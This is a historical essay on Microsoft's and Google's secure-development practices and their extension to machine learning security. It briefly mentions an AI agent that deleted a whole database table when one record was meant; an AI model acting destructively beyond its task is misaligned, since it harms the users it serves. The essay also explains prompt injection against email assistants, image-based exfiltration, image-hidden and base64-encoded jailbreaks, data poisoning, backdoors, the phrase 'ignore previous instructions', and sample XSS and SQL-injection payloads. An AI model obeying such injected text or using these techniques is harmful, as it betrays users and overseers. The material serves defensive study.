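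The long-term trend was also less flattering. Naraine reported that Microsoft's yearly total of bulletins fell from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004. But Schneier (2009) wrote in *Six Years of Patch Tuesdays* that more than twice as many flaws had been reported in Microsoft products over the latest two years as in 2004 and 2005. This increase shows that the early fall in bulletins proved little, though it doesn't show that the SDL failed, since the range of products and the number of people attacking them can both change in that time. By 2010 Microsoft was less keen on this measure. In the headline of its *Q&A* (2010), an excerpt from an interview with Lipner, the company warned readers not to judge its security by the number of its bulletins.

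Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher, produced better evidence by fuzzing several versions of Office. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner says that Kaminsky's tests found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and 7 potential ones in Office 2010. Because the versions were tested in the same way, the difference does not come from people searching one version harder than another. But the SDL had developers use fuzzing too, so the tests covered the kind of flaw they were best prepared to remove and could not measure how well they handled design flaws.

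Lipner and Howard considered their results encouraging but wrote that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims. That caution seems about right for the bulletin counts, but with the Office tests added, the case that the SDL reduced coding flaws is fairly strong.

### From boxed products to cloud services

Microsoft developed the SDL for software that it sold in boxes and customers ran themselves. Microsoft runs its cloud services itself, so its mistakes in operating them can create security risks even when the software was built securely. The 2010 description of the SDL covers only development and leaves "operational" threats to other groups.

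Microsoft dissolved Trustworthy Computing as a separate group in September 2014. SecurityWeek reported that some of the group's members were among 2,100 employees Microsoft laid off, and that most of the others moved to the cloud division or the legal department. Scott Charney, the group's head, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014) that he had designed the changes himself and that they did not reflect a loss of commitment. He argued that processes built for "boxed products on a three-year ship cycle" were no longer enough and that security staff should sit closer to the engineers building the cloud. His team kept company-wide responsibility for the SDL and for a separate program on operational security.

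The bug bar changed as Microsoft's products did. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* still tells teams never to relax it, but the example is now a deadline for fixing serious flaws instead of a ban on releasing software that has them. A deadline suits a service that changes constantly, but customers may be using the flawed version while the team fixes it. Microsoft later wrote a version of the bug bar for AI systems.

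### The 2023 intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included outside experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "should never have occurred."

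When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail system checks the signature and lets the holder in. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to make their own tokens.

The key should not have worked, for two reasons. First, it dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, and it had no alarm to warn anyone that a key was getting old. Second, the key was only for consumer accounts, but the hackers used it to open government mailboxes. Microsoft had set up a shared list of signing keys for its consumer and business systems at customers' request, and had not properly updated the code that was supposed to tell the two apart.

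Threat modeling is meant to catch failures like the second one. The shared list connected two previously separate systems, and a team that updated its diagram would have had a reason to ask whether a consumer key could now pass for a business one. The first failure is harder to fit into the SDL. Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys wasn't part of a product release, so a review tied to releases might never have examined it. The consumer identity system was also more than 20 years old, and Howard had warned in 2007 that old code deserved attention first.

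The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, after noticing unusual activity in a log available only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, but still did not know when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review. In September 2023, Microsoft had published a probable explanation, which it soon realized it had no evidence for. It corrected this publicly in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

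The Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", quoted Gates's 2002 memo and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos." The board based part of its case on a comparison with Google, Amazon and Oracle, which described their own practices to the board and had an interest in looking good. Still, the defenses it recommended were practical, since each was already in use at one or more major cloud companies. The board also advised Microsoft's leaders to consider holding back new features until security had improved substantially.

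### Putting security first again

In November 2023, before the report came out, Microsoft (2023) began its response by announcing the Secure Future Initiative, a plan to change how it developed software, protected identities and fixed flaws. It would turn the SDL into a "dynamic SDL" that adds protections continuously as engineers write, test and run code, and it would automate more of its threat modeling. It also promised to move signing keys into specially protected hardware and replace them automatically, with no human access, which directly addresses the 2021 failure.

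Chief executive Satya Nadella sent all employees his own memo, *Prioritizing security above all else*, which Cloud Wars dates to May 3, 2024. He told anyone facing a tradeoff between security and another priority to "Do security", even if this delayed new features or reduced support for old systems. Gates had given nearly the same instruction in 2002. Nadella added that part of senior executives' pay would depend on progress toward meeting the company's security plans. Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* reported that security would also become part of every employee's performance review. In 2002, Schneier and Shostack had quoted an Associated Press report of a similar Microsoft plan to tie product engineers' raises and bonuses to the security of their products.

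## How Google learned to remove whole classes of bugs, 2010 to 2024

Google, which the Cyber Safety Review Board compared favorably with Microsoft, had suffered a serious intrusion of its own more than a decade earlier. On January 12, 2010, Google disclosed in a blog post, *A new approach to China*, that an attack from China had led to the theft of some of its intellectual property. It had detected the attack in mid-December 2009 and then found that at least twenty other large companies had been targeted. Villeneuve (2010), in *Google's New Approach*, noted that the attackers had tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that the Chinese government's role was unclear.

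The best-known result was that Google redesigned how its employees access internal systems. A separate change in how its developers write code probably had more influence on the 2025 agent guidance.

### BeyondCorp and zero trust

Companies usually put a firewall around their internal network and trust the machines inside it more than those outside. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, argued that an intruder who gets through the firewall has fairly easy access to everything behind it. Mobile devices and cloud services were also making the boundary harder to enforce. Google's alternative, BeyondCorp, was to remove the privileged internal network and move the company's applications onto the internet.

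An employee who opens one of these applications in a café gets the same treatment as one at a desk in the office. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues write in *BeyondCorp: Design to Deployment at Google* that the system treats both internal and external networks as "completely untrusted." It checks the employee's identity and uses evidence about the device to set a level of access. *BeyondCorp 5* (2017) lists some of that evidence, including the device's assigned owner, installed software, patch level and last security scan.

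Every request goes through the same core infrastructure, so the design comes close to what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. A fault in that infrastructure also slows down the whole workforce, so Google ran BeyondCorp with the methods of its site reliability engineers, the staff who keep its services running (Google, 2019). Some services, such as emergency access networks and systems that needed very fast connections, did not fit the design. In another post that year, Google (2019) wrote that the usual first step was to look for a way to do without the service.

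This approach became known as "zero trust." By July 2018, eWeek was calling BeyondCorp a "so-called zero-trust model" in *Google Outlines Best Practices for Zero-Trust Data Access Controls*. Google Cloud calls it Google's implementation of that model and credits ideas from the wider community as well as Google's own experience. The name is a little misleading, because Google Cloud's *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd* says the idea is not to "trust nothing" but to avoid trusting any single component implicitly. Google applied the same idea to the systems that run its services. In *Google BeyondCorp*, Risk (2021) credits Google with the first large-scale use of modern zero trust and says it inspired a new consensus among security specialists. She was writing about BeyondCorp's limitations on another vendor's blog, so she had little reason to favor Google.

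It is less certain how directly the attack led to BeyondCorp. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a page on a BeyondCorp website that Google does not run, presents the project as a response to the attack, and Google Cloud also dates the project's start to 2009. But Google only detected the attack in mid-December, so a response that began in 2009 must have started within about two weeks. That is possible, though some of the thinking may have been older.

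BeyondCorp would not have stopped the email assistant that forwarded a contract to a stranger, because the right user had logged in on an approved device and the stranger did not need to log in at all.

### Cross-site scripting

Christoph Kern, a Google security engineer who later co-wrote the 2025 agent paper, worked on flaws inside applications. Two of the most common are cross-site scripting and SQL injection. In both, a program puts untrusted text into something that other software then runs as code.

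*Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) explains cross-site scripting (XSS) with an imaginary photo-sharing site. When one user invites another to view an album, the site shows the second user a notification that includes the album's title. The site builds the notification by joining the title to its own HTML, the markup language of web pages.

Suppose an attacker names an album `<img src=x onerror=steal()>`. The victim's browser reads the `<` as the start of markup and tries to load an image called "x." That image doesn't exist, so the browser follows the `onerror` instruction and runs the attacker's `steal()` program. That program has the victim's authority on the site, so it can read or change whatever the victim can.

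The remedy is to "escape" the title, which means replacing each character that has a special meaning in HTML with a code that displays it, such as `&lt;` for `<`. The browser then shows the title as text instead of running any script in it.

Although the remedy is simple, XSS was still the most common type of web vulnerability that outsiders reported to Google in 2014. One reason is that the right treatment depends on where the text goes. In another of Kern's examples, after users log in, the photo site sends them back to the page they were on, and it takes that page's address from the current link. An attacker can supply an address that starts with `javascript:`, which makes the browser run the rest of the address as a program. Escaping HTML characters doesn't prevent this, so the site has to check that the address is an ordinary web address.

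Reviewers also struggle to find out where text came from. To check an unescaped album title, they have to trace it back to the database and then to the user who typed it, perhaps months earlier. The same database may also hold safe text written by the company. A large application can have thousands of these paths, and they change as developers work on it. Kern had advised companies to train developers and review their code. He still thought this helped, but concluded that it could not give much confidence that a large application was free of XSS.

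Google made a template system, rather than the developers of individual applications, responsible for making inserted data safe. Developers write a template, which is a page with blanks in it, and the system fills each blank according to its purpose, escaping text in the body of the page and checking addresses in links. Other systems could do this too, but unlike Google's strict version, they let developers switch the protection off.

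Some blanks need real markup. Users of the photo site can write profiles with colors and links, which escaping would ruin. In Kern's example, a developer turns off escaping for profiles because the site's text editor produces only harmless markup. But the editor runs in the user's browser, where an attacker can tamper with it.

The strict system escapes all text, even text that happens to be safe, unless it has a special type called SafeHtml. A type is a label that the programming language uses to restrict what code can do with a value. Only a few libraries that security engineers have reviewed can create SafeHtml, for example by passing the profile through a filter that removes anything executable. Reviewers therefore only have to examine the filter.

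### SQL injection

SQL injection is the same mistake made with a database. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose the web mail server from the earlier threat model lets users search their own messages by sender. A developer could write the search in two ways:

```go
// Vulnerable: the input becomes part of the query
q1 := "SELECT body FROM mail WHERE owner = ? AND sender = '" + input + "'"
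db.Query(q1, userID)

// Parameterized: the input travels separately
q2 := "SELECT body FROM mail WHERE owner = ? AND sender = ?"
db.Query(q2, userID, input)
```

Both versions work if the user searches for an ordinary address. But if the user types `' OR '1'='1` into the vulnerable version, the first quotation mark ends the sender's name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the query. The database then looks for messages that either belong to this user and have a blank sender, or meet the condition that 1 equals 1. Every message meets the second condition, so the database returns everyone's mail.

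In the parameterized version, each question mark is a placeholder for a value. The database treats whatever the user types only as a sender's name, so if the user types `' OR '1'='1`, it searches for a sender with that name and finds none.

Security specialists widely recommended parameterized queries, but `db.Query` accepts both versions, so a developer in a hurry can still write the vulnerable one. Once the program has joined the pieces of `q1`, nothing in the result shows which piece came from the user. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google prevented this mistake with another special type, TrustedSqlString. Developers have to build a TrustedSqlString from trusted pieces, such as text written in the program itself. Google's database functions accept only this type, so the vulnerable version does not compile.

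A programmer could get around this by looking up each character of the user's input in a table of approved characters and building a "trusted" string one character at a time. Kern says this has not been a significant problem at Google, because such code is so obviously inappropriate that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. The method protects well-meaning developers from their own mistakes but gives no assurance against malicious ones. It would also give no assurance against a coding agent that has taken instructions from a stranger.

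### What Google reports

Kern's first figures came from two large applications. One had 31 XSS bugs in 2012, switched to strict escaping in early 2013, and had four in the year to mid-2014, none of them in the last six months. The other, which was still switching, went from 21 bugs to nine over the same period. Kern called these results anecdotal because code size and developer training also affect the number of bugs.

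The later figures cover far more software. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024) reports that Google used to find tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year in each large application such as Gmail. By 2024, the number across all applications built on its protected frameworks was in the low single digits, and some of the remaining risk came from old components that Google had exempted. In 2025, Kern wrote that hundreds of applications together had averaged less than one XSS report a year over several years. This figure is lower, perhaps because it leaves out the exempted components. Google Photos, which used the protected frameworks from the start, has never had a reported XSS vulnerability. Kern also says that the hundreds of applications using the protected database functions have had no SQL injection reports in more than a decade.

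These are Google's own counts of reports, so they share some limitations with Microsoft's bulletin counts. But Google pays outsiders to report flaws, so it is unlikely that the numbers fell because people stopped looking. XSS and SQL injection also did not disappear elsewhere. In 2023, they ranked second and third on an industry list of weaknesses that persist year after year. The evidence for Google's method is therefore stronger than the evidence for the SDL, though it covers a narrower set of flaws.

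### Making the platform responsible

*Secure by Design at Google* (Kern, 2024) compares this kind of design to an electrical extension cord. A cord with a plug on both ends would carry electricity, but anyone who connected it to the wall first would be holding live metal prongs. A warning label would do little to prevent this. A safe cord has a socket on one end, so users can connect things in any order without exposing live metal.

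Kern argues that "developers are users, too." Even experts make mistakes when they face thousands of chances to make the same one, so he blames the tools that allow the mistake. He thinks the platform should either prevent the error or make it harmless. For example, a program might try to access the 50th item in a list of 42. In C, it may read or overwrite whatever lies beyond the list, which attackers can exploit. Java, Go and Rust check the position first and stop with an error. The program may crash, but the attacker gets nothing useful out of memory. Android's developers began to favor such languages for new code around 2019. Memory errors fell from 76% of the system's vulnerabilities that year to 24% in 2024, even though most of the code was still in the older languages.

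Kern starts the design of such a platform with an invariant, a property that must hold no matter what users or attackers do. For SQL injection, the invariant is that every query in the program, for every possible input, consists only of trusted text, with outside values supplied separately. Training and code review cannot guarantee this, because a single oversight breaks it. Google enforces such rules automatically and requires an expert's approval for exceptions.

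The SDL put more of this work on individual product teams. Kern considers it wasteful for each team to write a complete threat model from scratch. Every web application needs protection against XSS, and every internal service has to check who is calling it, so Google builds solutions to these problems into shared frameworks. Each team still has to consider the threats particular to its product, which are different for a banking application and a photo editor. The frameworks also protect each new version automatically, whereas a human review covers only the version reviewed.

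A small team at Google maintains the protected web libraries for many thousands of developers. But converting old code can be very expensive, and the method works best for a company that can make all its developers use the same tools. The case for prevention has since become stronger. Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026) warns of attacks that can identify thousands of vulnerabilities in minutes, too fast for manual patching to keep up.

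### Why the method needs a formal grammar

All of Kern's defenses against injection depend on a formal grammar, a complete set of rules for how software interprets text. SQL's grammar determines where a value can appear in a query, so a placeholder can go there. HTML's grammar determines which characters begin markup, so a template system can escape them. Without such rules, a developer could not define what it means for a user's input to remain data.

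English has no formal rules for separating instructions from data. "Forward the latest contract to this address" contains no special characters to escape. A strict template would display the sentence safely on a web page, but an email assistant that read the page might still obey it. Google's Secure AI Framework nevertheless compared prompt injection with SQL injection in 2023, a comparison other specialists later rejected.

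Kern's methods still work for the ordinary software around a model. Díaz and colleagues warn that an application that displays an agent's output without escaping it can be vulnerable to XSS, and they recommend the usual remedies. They also describe a subtler leak, in which an attacker tricks the agent into including an image whose address contains private data. The browser sends the data to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. The application therefore also has to limit which sites it loads images from, because the image has an ordinary web address and would pass the check that solves the login problem on the photo site.

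### Planning for accidents and attacks together

Much of this thinking appears in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which contains the App Engine story. Beyer had also co-written the BeyondCorp articles. The book's chapter on least privilege begins with zero trust, using the example of a network port in a conference room, which should give a visitor no more access than any other internet connection.

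Google's chapter on resilience, which the agent paper cites for defense in depth, retells the story of the Trojan Horse. The Trojans could have inspected the horse before bringing it in, and they could have kept it in a locked courtyard so that any soldiers the inspection missed couldn't reach the city. An email with hidden instructions gets in the same way, because the user's own assistant opens it. Limiting what the assistant can do afterward serves the same purpose as the locked courtyard.

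The book treats accidents and attacks as related problems. Google's chapter on adversaries compares human attackers with hardware failures, sudden popularity and fishing boats that cut undersea cables. Only the attackers act deliberately, but engineers who want a resilient system need to study both kinds of threat. The resilience chapter advises designers to assume any component can fail because of physical damage, a bug, a bad setting or an intruder. The recovery chapter recommends the same defenses against a malicious insider as against an outsider with stolen credentials.

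Accidents and attacks sometimes call for opposite designs. An electronic lock that opens during a power failure helps people escape a fire, but it also lets in a burglar who cuts the power. Limiting authority mostly avoids this conflict.

Google applied such limits to its own administrators, the people Kohnfelder and Garg had thought Microsoft's products could do very little to stop. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, Kern describes a rule called Zero Touch Prod, which bars anyone from changing Google's live systems directly. Trusted automation must make each change or trusted software must check it first, with an emergency override that leaves a record. One way to enforce this is a "safe proxy", a program that sits between the engineer and the live systems. It can reject an unsafe command, require a second person's approval, record what happened and slow down a series of destructive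 actions. Kern recommends it as protection against honest mistakes as well as malicious insiders and stolen accounts. A proxy like this could have stopped the agent that deleted a whole database table when its user meant one record, regardless of why the agent tried to do it.

The safe proxy is a more likely ancestor of Google's policy engine than Anderson's reference monitor. The proxy and the policy engine both check proposed actions before they happen and can ask for a person's approval, and Kern wrote about both within about fifteen months. But this evidence is indirect, because the agent paper does not mention safe proxies.

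The origin of least privilege is clearer. Both of Kern's 2024 papers cite Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 article, and one refers readers to it for principles such as least privilege. Kern also co-wrote the agent paper, so he knew the original source of the "traditional least privilege" that the agent paper extends.

Kern's work may also explain why Google counts an agent's accidents as a security risk. In *Secure by Design at Google*, Kern defines safety as preventing mishaps and security as protecting against adversaries, but says he will often use "security" to mean both. One of his examples of secure design is Gmail's autocomplete for email addresses, which keeps a typo from sending a message to the wrong person. A year later, he and his co-authors used a similar example, in which an agent emails the wrong Mike.

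## Applying software security methods to machine learning, 2019 to early 2025

Kern's methods work when programmers can state exactly what a program should do, but machine learning (ML) is used for tasks where they can't. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect messages that people have labeled as spam or ordinary mail. A training program then adjusts a model, which is a large set of numbers, until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for separating spam from other mail, so reviewers can't find one in the code.

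Microsoft's security engineers began adapting the SDL to machine learning systems before chatbots became popular. In November 2019 they published a list of ways these systems fail, a guide to threat modeling them and a bug bar for AI. Google published its own framework in 2023.

### Attacks that break no access rule

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center listed 17 kinds of failure. They consulted 23 outside partners. Researchers had written more than 200 papers on attacks against ML in two years, and engineers, lawyers and policymakers could not keep up.

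An adversary causes eleven of the failures intentionally. The other six are unintentional, with the system producing "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome." "Failure Modes in Machine Learning" lists whether each attack violates confidentiality, integrity or availability, as a security engineer would expect. It also lists whether the attacker breaks any technical rule about access, which does not happen in seven of the eleven attacks.

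Model stealing is one of the seven. Researchers copied a model that predicts credit risk by sending it 1,150 queries in less than ten minutes. The service answered each query as it was supposed to. In another of the seven, the attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reports a normal scan as abnormal. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that this attacker submits an image just as a legitimate user would. Anderson's reference monitor would have allowed all of these requests. It would also have allowed the stranger's message to the email assistant, since anyone may send mail.

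Most of the remaining four attacks involve a trusted party that misuses its access. For example, a company that trains models for others could plant a backdoor that makes a model for reading street signs mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it has a certain sticker. This resembles what Kohnfelder and Garg called trust abuse in 1999.

The examples of unintentional failure come largely from AI safety research. In one, from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way. In another, researchers trained a simulated agent to avoid lava, and it failed when they moved the lava slightly. Siva Kumar and colleagues list these failures as compromising the "safety of the system" rather than its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Microsoft's security guidance was therefore drawing on AI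 safety research by 2019.

The list was so broad that it mixed different kinds of problem. In *Failure Modes in ML*, posted to a mailing list for system safety engineers, Pai (2019) observed that some entries are failures of the software and others are failures of the process that produced it, and asked whether it was common to combine them. "Incomplete testing," for example, is a reason a model might fail, not a way in which it fails. The objection is fair, because a team would fix the two kinds of problem in different places.

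### Training data in the threat model

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) supplements the SDL's existing threat modeling method. Marshall and colleagues wrote it for both security engineers and data scientists, whose skills rarely overlap. Their main change concerns trust boundaries. They tell teams to assume that someone has compromised the training data and its provider, and to include the systems that store this data in the threat model.

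Suppose the web mail server from the earlier sections gets a spam filter that retrains every night on the messages users have marked as spam. The diagram then needs a training program, a model and a store of labeled messages, which the "report spam" button writes to. Someone who opens a thousand accounts and marks a competitor's newsletter as spam may teach the filter to block it for everybody.

Using STRIDE, the team would check the new data store for tampering. But the usual defense is to control who can write to the store, which wouldn't stop these users because they are allowed to write to it. Marshall and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which someone keeps submitting a legitimate antivirus product as malware until a security system treats it as malicious.

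A small share of malicious data can greatly change a model's output. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers attacked a model that calculates doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Adding malicious records at a rate of 8% changed the dose by 75% for half of the patients.

An attacker may also corrupt training data before it reaches the company that uses it. Marshall and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains its models on oil futures data from a well-known website. An attacker uses SQL injection to break into the website and change the figures, without exploiting any flaw in the company's own software. For cases like this, the guide lists questions for a security review, starting with "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" The review also covers whether the team could trace a bad record to the point where it entered the dataset,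 and whether it could go back to an earlier model. Marshall and colleagues considered data poisoning the greatest security threat to ML at the time, because there was no standard way to detect it and developers relied heavily on unchecked public data.

They also asked teams to identify ways their product might harm people physically or psychologically, a type of harm STRIDE has no category for. They called any such scenario a "catastrophic risk."

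To help security engineers judge unfamiliar attacks, the guide gives most of them a "traditional parallel" and a severity from Microsoft's usual scale:

| Attack | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Altering an input to get a particular wrong answer | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Altering an input to make the model less confident | Temporary denial of service | Important |
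| Poisoning data to change particular answers | An attacker's program hidden on a company machine | Critical |
| Reconstructing private training data from the model's answers | Covert information disclosure | Important, or critical if the data is sensitive |
| Copying a model by querying it | "Read-only tampering" or information disclosure | Important or moderate |
| Finding out whether a person's record was in the training data | A data privacy problem | None, because it is "not a security issue" |

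Some of these parallels are strained. Marshall and colleagues compare altered inputs to elevation of privilege because the attacker "is now in control of your model", but a few lines earlier they write that the result is not necessarily an elevation of privilege. The attacker has changed the model's answer without gaining any permission. They end their parallel for model stealing with a question mark, and "read-only tampering" is nearly a contradiction.

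Siva Kumar and colleagues had also noticed that the developers and lawyers they consulted often matched ML failures to familiar attacks such as data theft, and they created the taxonomy partly to show how the failures differed. The parallels were useful for deciding how urgently to respond but were a poor guide to choosing the response. For example, the usual remedy for elevation of privilege is better authorization, which would not stop someone already authorized to send X-rays from sending an altered one.

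### Flaws with no line of code to patch

The AI bug bar by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) is a tool Microsoft's security engineers made for deciding what to fix. It covers only malicious behavior that would lead to a security incident or a fix, so it includes the attacks in their taxonomy of failures but none of the accidents. The ordinary bug bar had much the same gap.

Teams that use a bug bar also assume that someone can fix the bug. A developer can fix a SQL injection flaw in the mail server's search feature by replacing one line of code, then confirm that the attack no longer works. When the spam filter blocks a legitimate newsletter, the team has no such line to replace. It can retrain the model on more examples, put another filter in front of it or withdraw it, but retraining may change how the model handles other messages.

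When Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, Microsoft took it offline. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, pointed out that a company may not be able to do this with a model that runs on customers' devices. They added that nobody knew how to confirm that a repaired model worked as well as the old one and lacked its weaknesses.

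Even reproducing a flaw can be hard, because generative models (models that produce text or images) can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a prompt makes a model misbehave 1% of the time, independently on each attempt. A tester who sends it 50 times has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. An attacker who can send it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The SDL's example of a release rule, that a product may not ship with known critical flaws, gives no guidance on a flaw like this. A team would have to choose an acceptable failure rate and run many tests to measure the model's actual rate.

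The 2020 paper also reported interviews with 28 organizations about how they secured their ML systems. Three said they secured them, 22 said they lacked the right tools, and the remaining three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. One security analyst was more worried about phishing and malware and said that attacks on ML looked "futuristic." Many analysts assumed that large companies had already hardened their ML toolkits against such attacks. Ten organizations said data poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and two chose altered inputs.

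The sample was small and leaned toward security-sensitive fields such as banking and health care. The interviewers left accidents out of the study. Because they were looking for where the SDL needed revising, they were bound to describe the problem as a set of gaps in it. Among other things, they found little guidance on writing secure ML code, no standard way to number and score ML vulnerabilities, and no shared catalog of attacks.

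### MITRE ATLAS and the AI Red Team

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, already had such a catalog for conventional attacks, called ATT&CK. It sorts intruders' actions into tactics (their goals at each stage) and techniques (how they pursue them). The interviewers proposed adding attacks on ML to it, since only five of the 28 organizations had a working knowledge of the subject. Later in 2020, Microsoft and MITRE published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which had the same layout as ATT&CK and became MITRE ATLAS the following year. ATLAS describes the steps of an attack in order, while STRIDE helps a team ask what could go wrong with each part of a system.

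Microsoft's AI Red Team uses both MITRE catalogs to record its work. The team grew out of the company's existing red teams and became official in 2018. By October 2024, it had tested more than 100 products that use generative AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) summed up that experience in January 2025. Siva Kumar, who had co-written all four earlier Microsoft documents, also co-wrote this paper, as did Bryan and Severi, who are listed first and second on the agent taxonomy that followed in April.

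One of the team's eight lessons is that attackers rarely need sophisticated mathematics. A model that could read images usually refused when testers typed a request for illegal content, but it often complied when they put the same request in a picture. Another lesson is that old software flaws still matter. An AI service for processing video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and a malicious file could exploit it to reach the company's internal systems. The company updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, both conventional security fixes.

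The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to find the names of a product's internal functions. It then used indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. The team ran the script and extracted users' private data, an attack it would not have found by testing the model alone.

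Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that defenses can reduce prompt injection but not eliminate it. They advise assuming that a language model given untrusted input "will produce arbitrary output", and that it may also reveal any private information in its input. For the email assistant, this means designing the system as if the model will eventually output a request to forward the contract. The permissions and checks around the model then determine what happens, an approach similar to the one Google's resilience chapter recommended for any component that might fail.

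They describe the goal as making an attack cost more than it is worth. This works against many kinds of crime but is hard to apply to an assistant that reads any message sent to it, because a stranger can send the same message to thousands of assistants for almost nothing.

The paper predicts that prompt injection will eventually be brought under control to the same degree as the buffer overflow, which it describes as "now largely mitigated" although it still occurs. The history of memory errors, the wider class that includes buffer overflows, is less encouraging. Their share of Android's vulnerabilities fell sharply only after developers began writing new code in languages that prevent them. Those languages can check a position against the length of a list, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a sentence in an email is an instruction.

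The red team did consider accidents. Its scheme for describing a test includes the person using the system, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user. The team thinks harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user encounters it than when an attacker extracts it. But the scheme takes its other terms from descriptions of attacks. In one case study, the team tested how a chatbot responds to someone in distress, such as a person thinking about self-harm. The record lists "Defense Evasion" as one of the tactics, although such a user is not trying to evade anything.

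Outsiders doubted how much red teaming could prove. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed AI red teaming and found it unclear what the term meant and how it related to the original practice in cybersecurity. They considered it potentially valuable, but wrote that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater." Anderson's panel had objected to tiger teams in 1972 for a similar reason, and the objection is stronger for systems whose failures may not show up in 50 attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues include among their lessons that the work of securing AI "will never be complete," and they do not claim that their tests certify a product.

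### Google's Secure AI Framework

In June 2023, Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which it described as inspired by practices it already used in software development, such as reviewing, testing and controlling the supply chain. SAIF has six elements, and each extends something that large companies' security departments already did:

| Element | Existing practice | Extension to AI |
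|---|---|---|
| Expand strong security foundations | Secure defaults, access control, encryption | Protect models and training data in the same way |
| Extend detection and response | Threat intelligence, incident response | Watch what goes into and comes out of models |
| Automate defenses | Tools that speed up security work | Use AI to analyze malware, with people making important decisions |
| Harmonize platform controls | Protections built into shared platforms | Add them to Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI developers |
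| Adapt controls | Red teams, lessons from incidents | Retrain models on newly discovered attacks |
| Put AI risks in their business context | Risk assessment | List every model in use and track where its data came from |

The element on platform controls resembles Kern's argument that the platform should protect developers from mistakes. In the announcement, Google also cites BeyondCorp and SLSA, a framework for protecting the software supply chain, as evidence that a security framework needs community support, but does not say that any element of SAIF came from them.

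SAIF is general, and much of it would apply to any new technology. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a guide to using it, tells companies to begin by reviewing which of their existing controls apply to AI, and then to add what is missing. Google takes the same approach to staff, arguing under the heading "Retain and retrain" that training current security staff in AI is quicker than hiring AI specialists who don't know the company. Following this advice would leave AI security largely to people who had learned security on ordinary software.

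### The comparison with SQL injection

SAIF's first element contains its most specific advice on prompt injection. Google writes that organizations can adapt defenses against SQL injection, "such as input sanitization and limiting", to help defend against prompt injection. SiliconANGLE (2023) described this approach as using software to remove the malicious parts of a prompt before the model receives it.

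The comparison holds for the cause of the two attacks. In both, a program combines untrusted text with trusted instructions, and whatever reads the result cannot tell them apart.

It is less helpful about the remedy. Sanitization removes or neutralizes dangerous characters in the input. Google's own applications rely on parameterized queries instead, yet SAIF recommends sanitization for prompts. This is probably because a language model has no separate channel in which text can only be data, so prompts have no equivalent of a parameterized query.

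Sanitization also works less well on prompts than on queries. A filter can check for well-known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions," but it would miss "Forward the latest contract to this address," which could be an attack or a routine request from a colleague. Blocking every such request would also block a lot of ordinary business mail.

A filter would also have to interpret every kind of input that the model can. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often follow instructions written in base64, a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols, while smaller models may not be able to decode them. A small, cheap model used to screen a large model's input could therefore let through an attack that only the large model can decode.

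Google did not promise that these measures would solve the problem, and a filter that stops common attacks is worth having. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect input sanitization to help. The danger is that a developer who considers SQL injection solved will assume that prompt injection can be solved the same way.

Google was aware of indirect prompt injection in 2023, since its one-page summary of SAIF links to an early paper on the attack by Greshake and colleagues. Google's later *SAIF Risk Map* calls prompt injection "an inherent risk in AI models", because a model can confuse instructions with input data. It still recommends filtering and better training as mitigations.

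### The SAIF Risk Map and agents

The Risk Map covers 15 risks, including data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. For each one, Google shows where the risk enters a model's development, where someone might notice it and where a company can reduce it. Google also assigns responsibility to the model's creator, the company that builds a product with the model, or both.

In *SAIF Risk Assessment*, Adkins and Venables (2024) announced a questionnaire that October to go with the map. A company answers questions about its AI systems and receives a list of its risks and suggested controls. Adkins had also co-written *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, so at least one person worked on both Google's earlier security engineering and its AI guidance.

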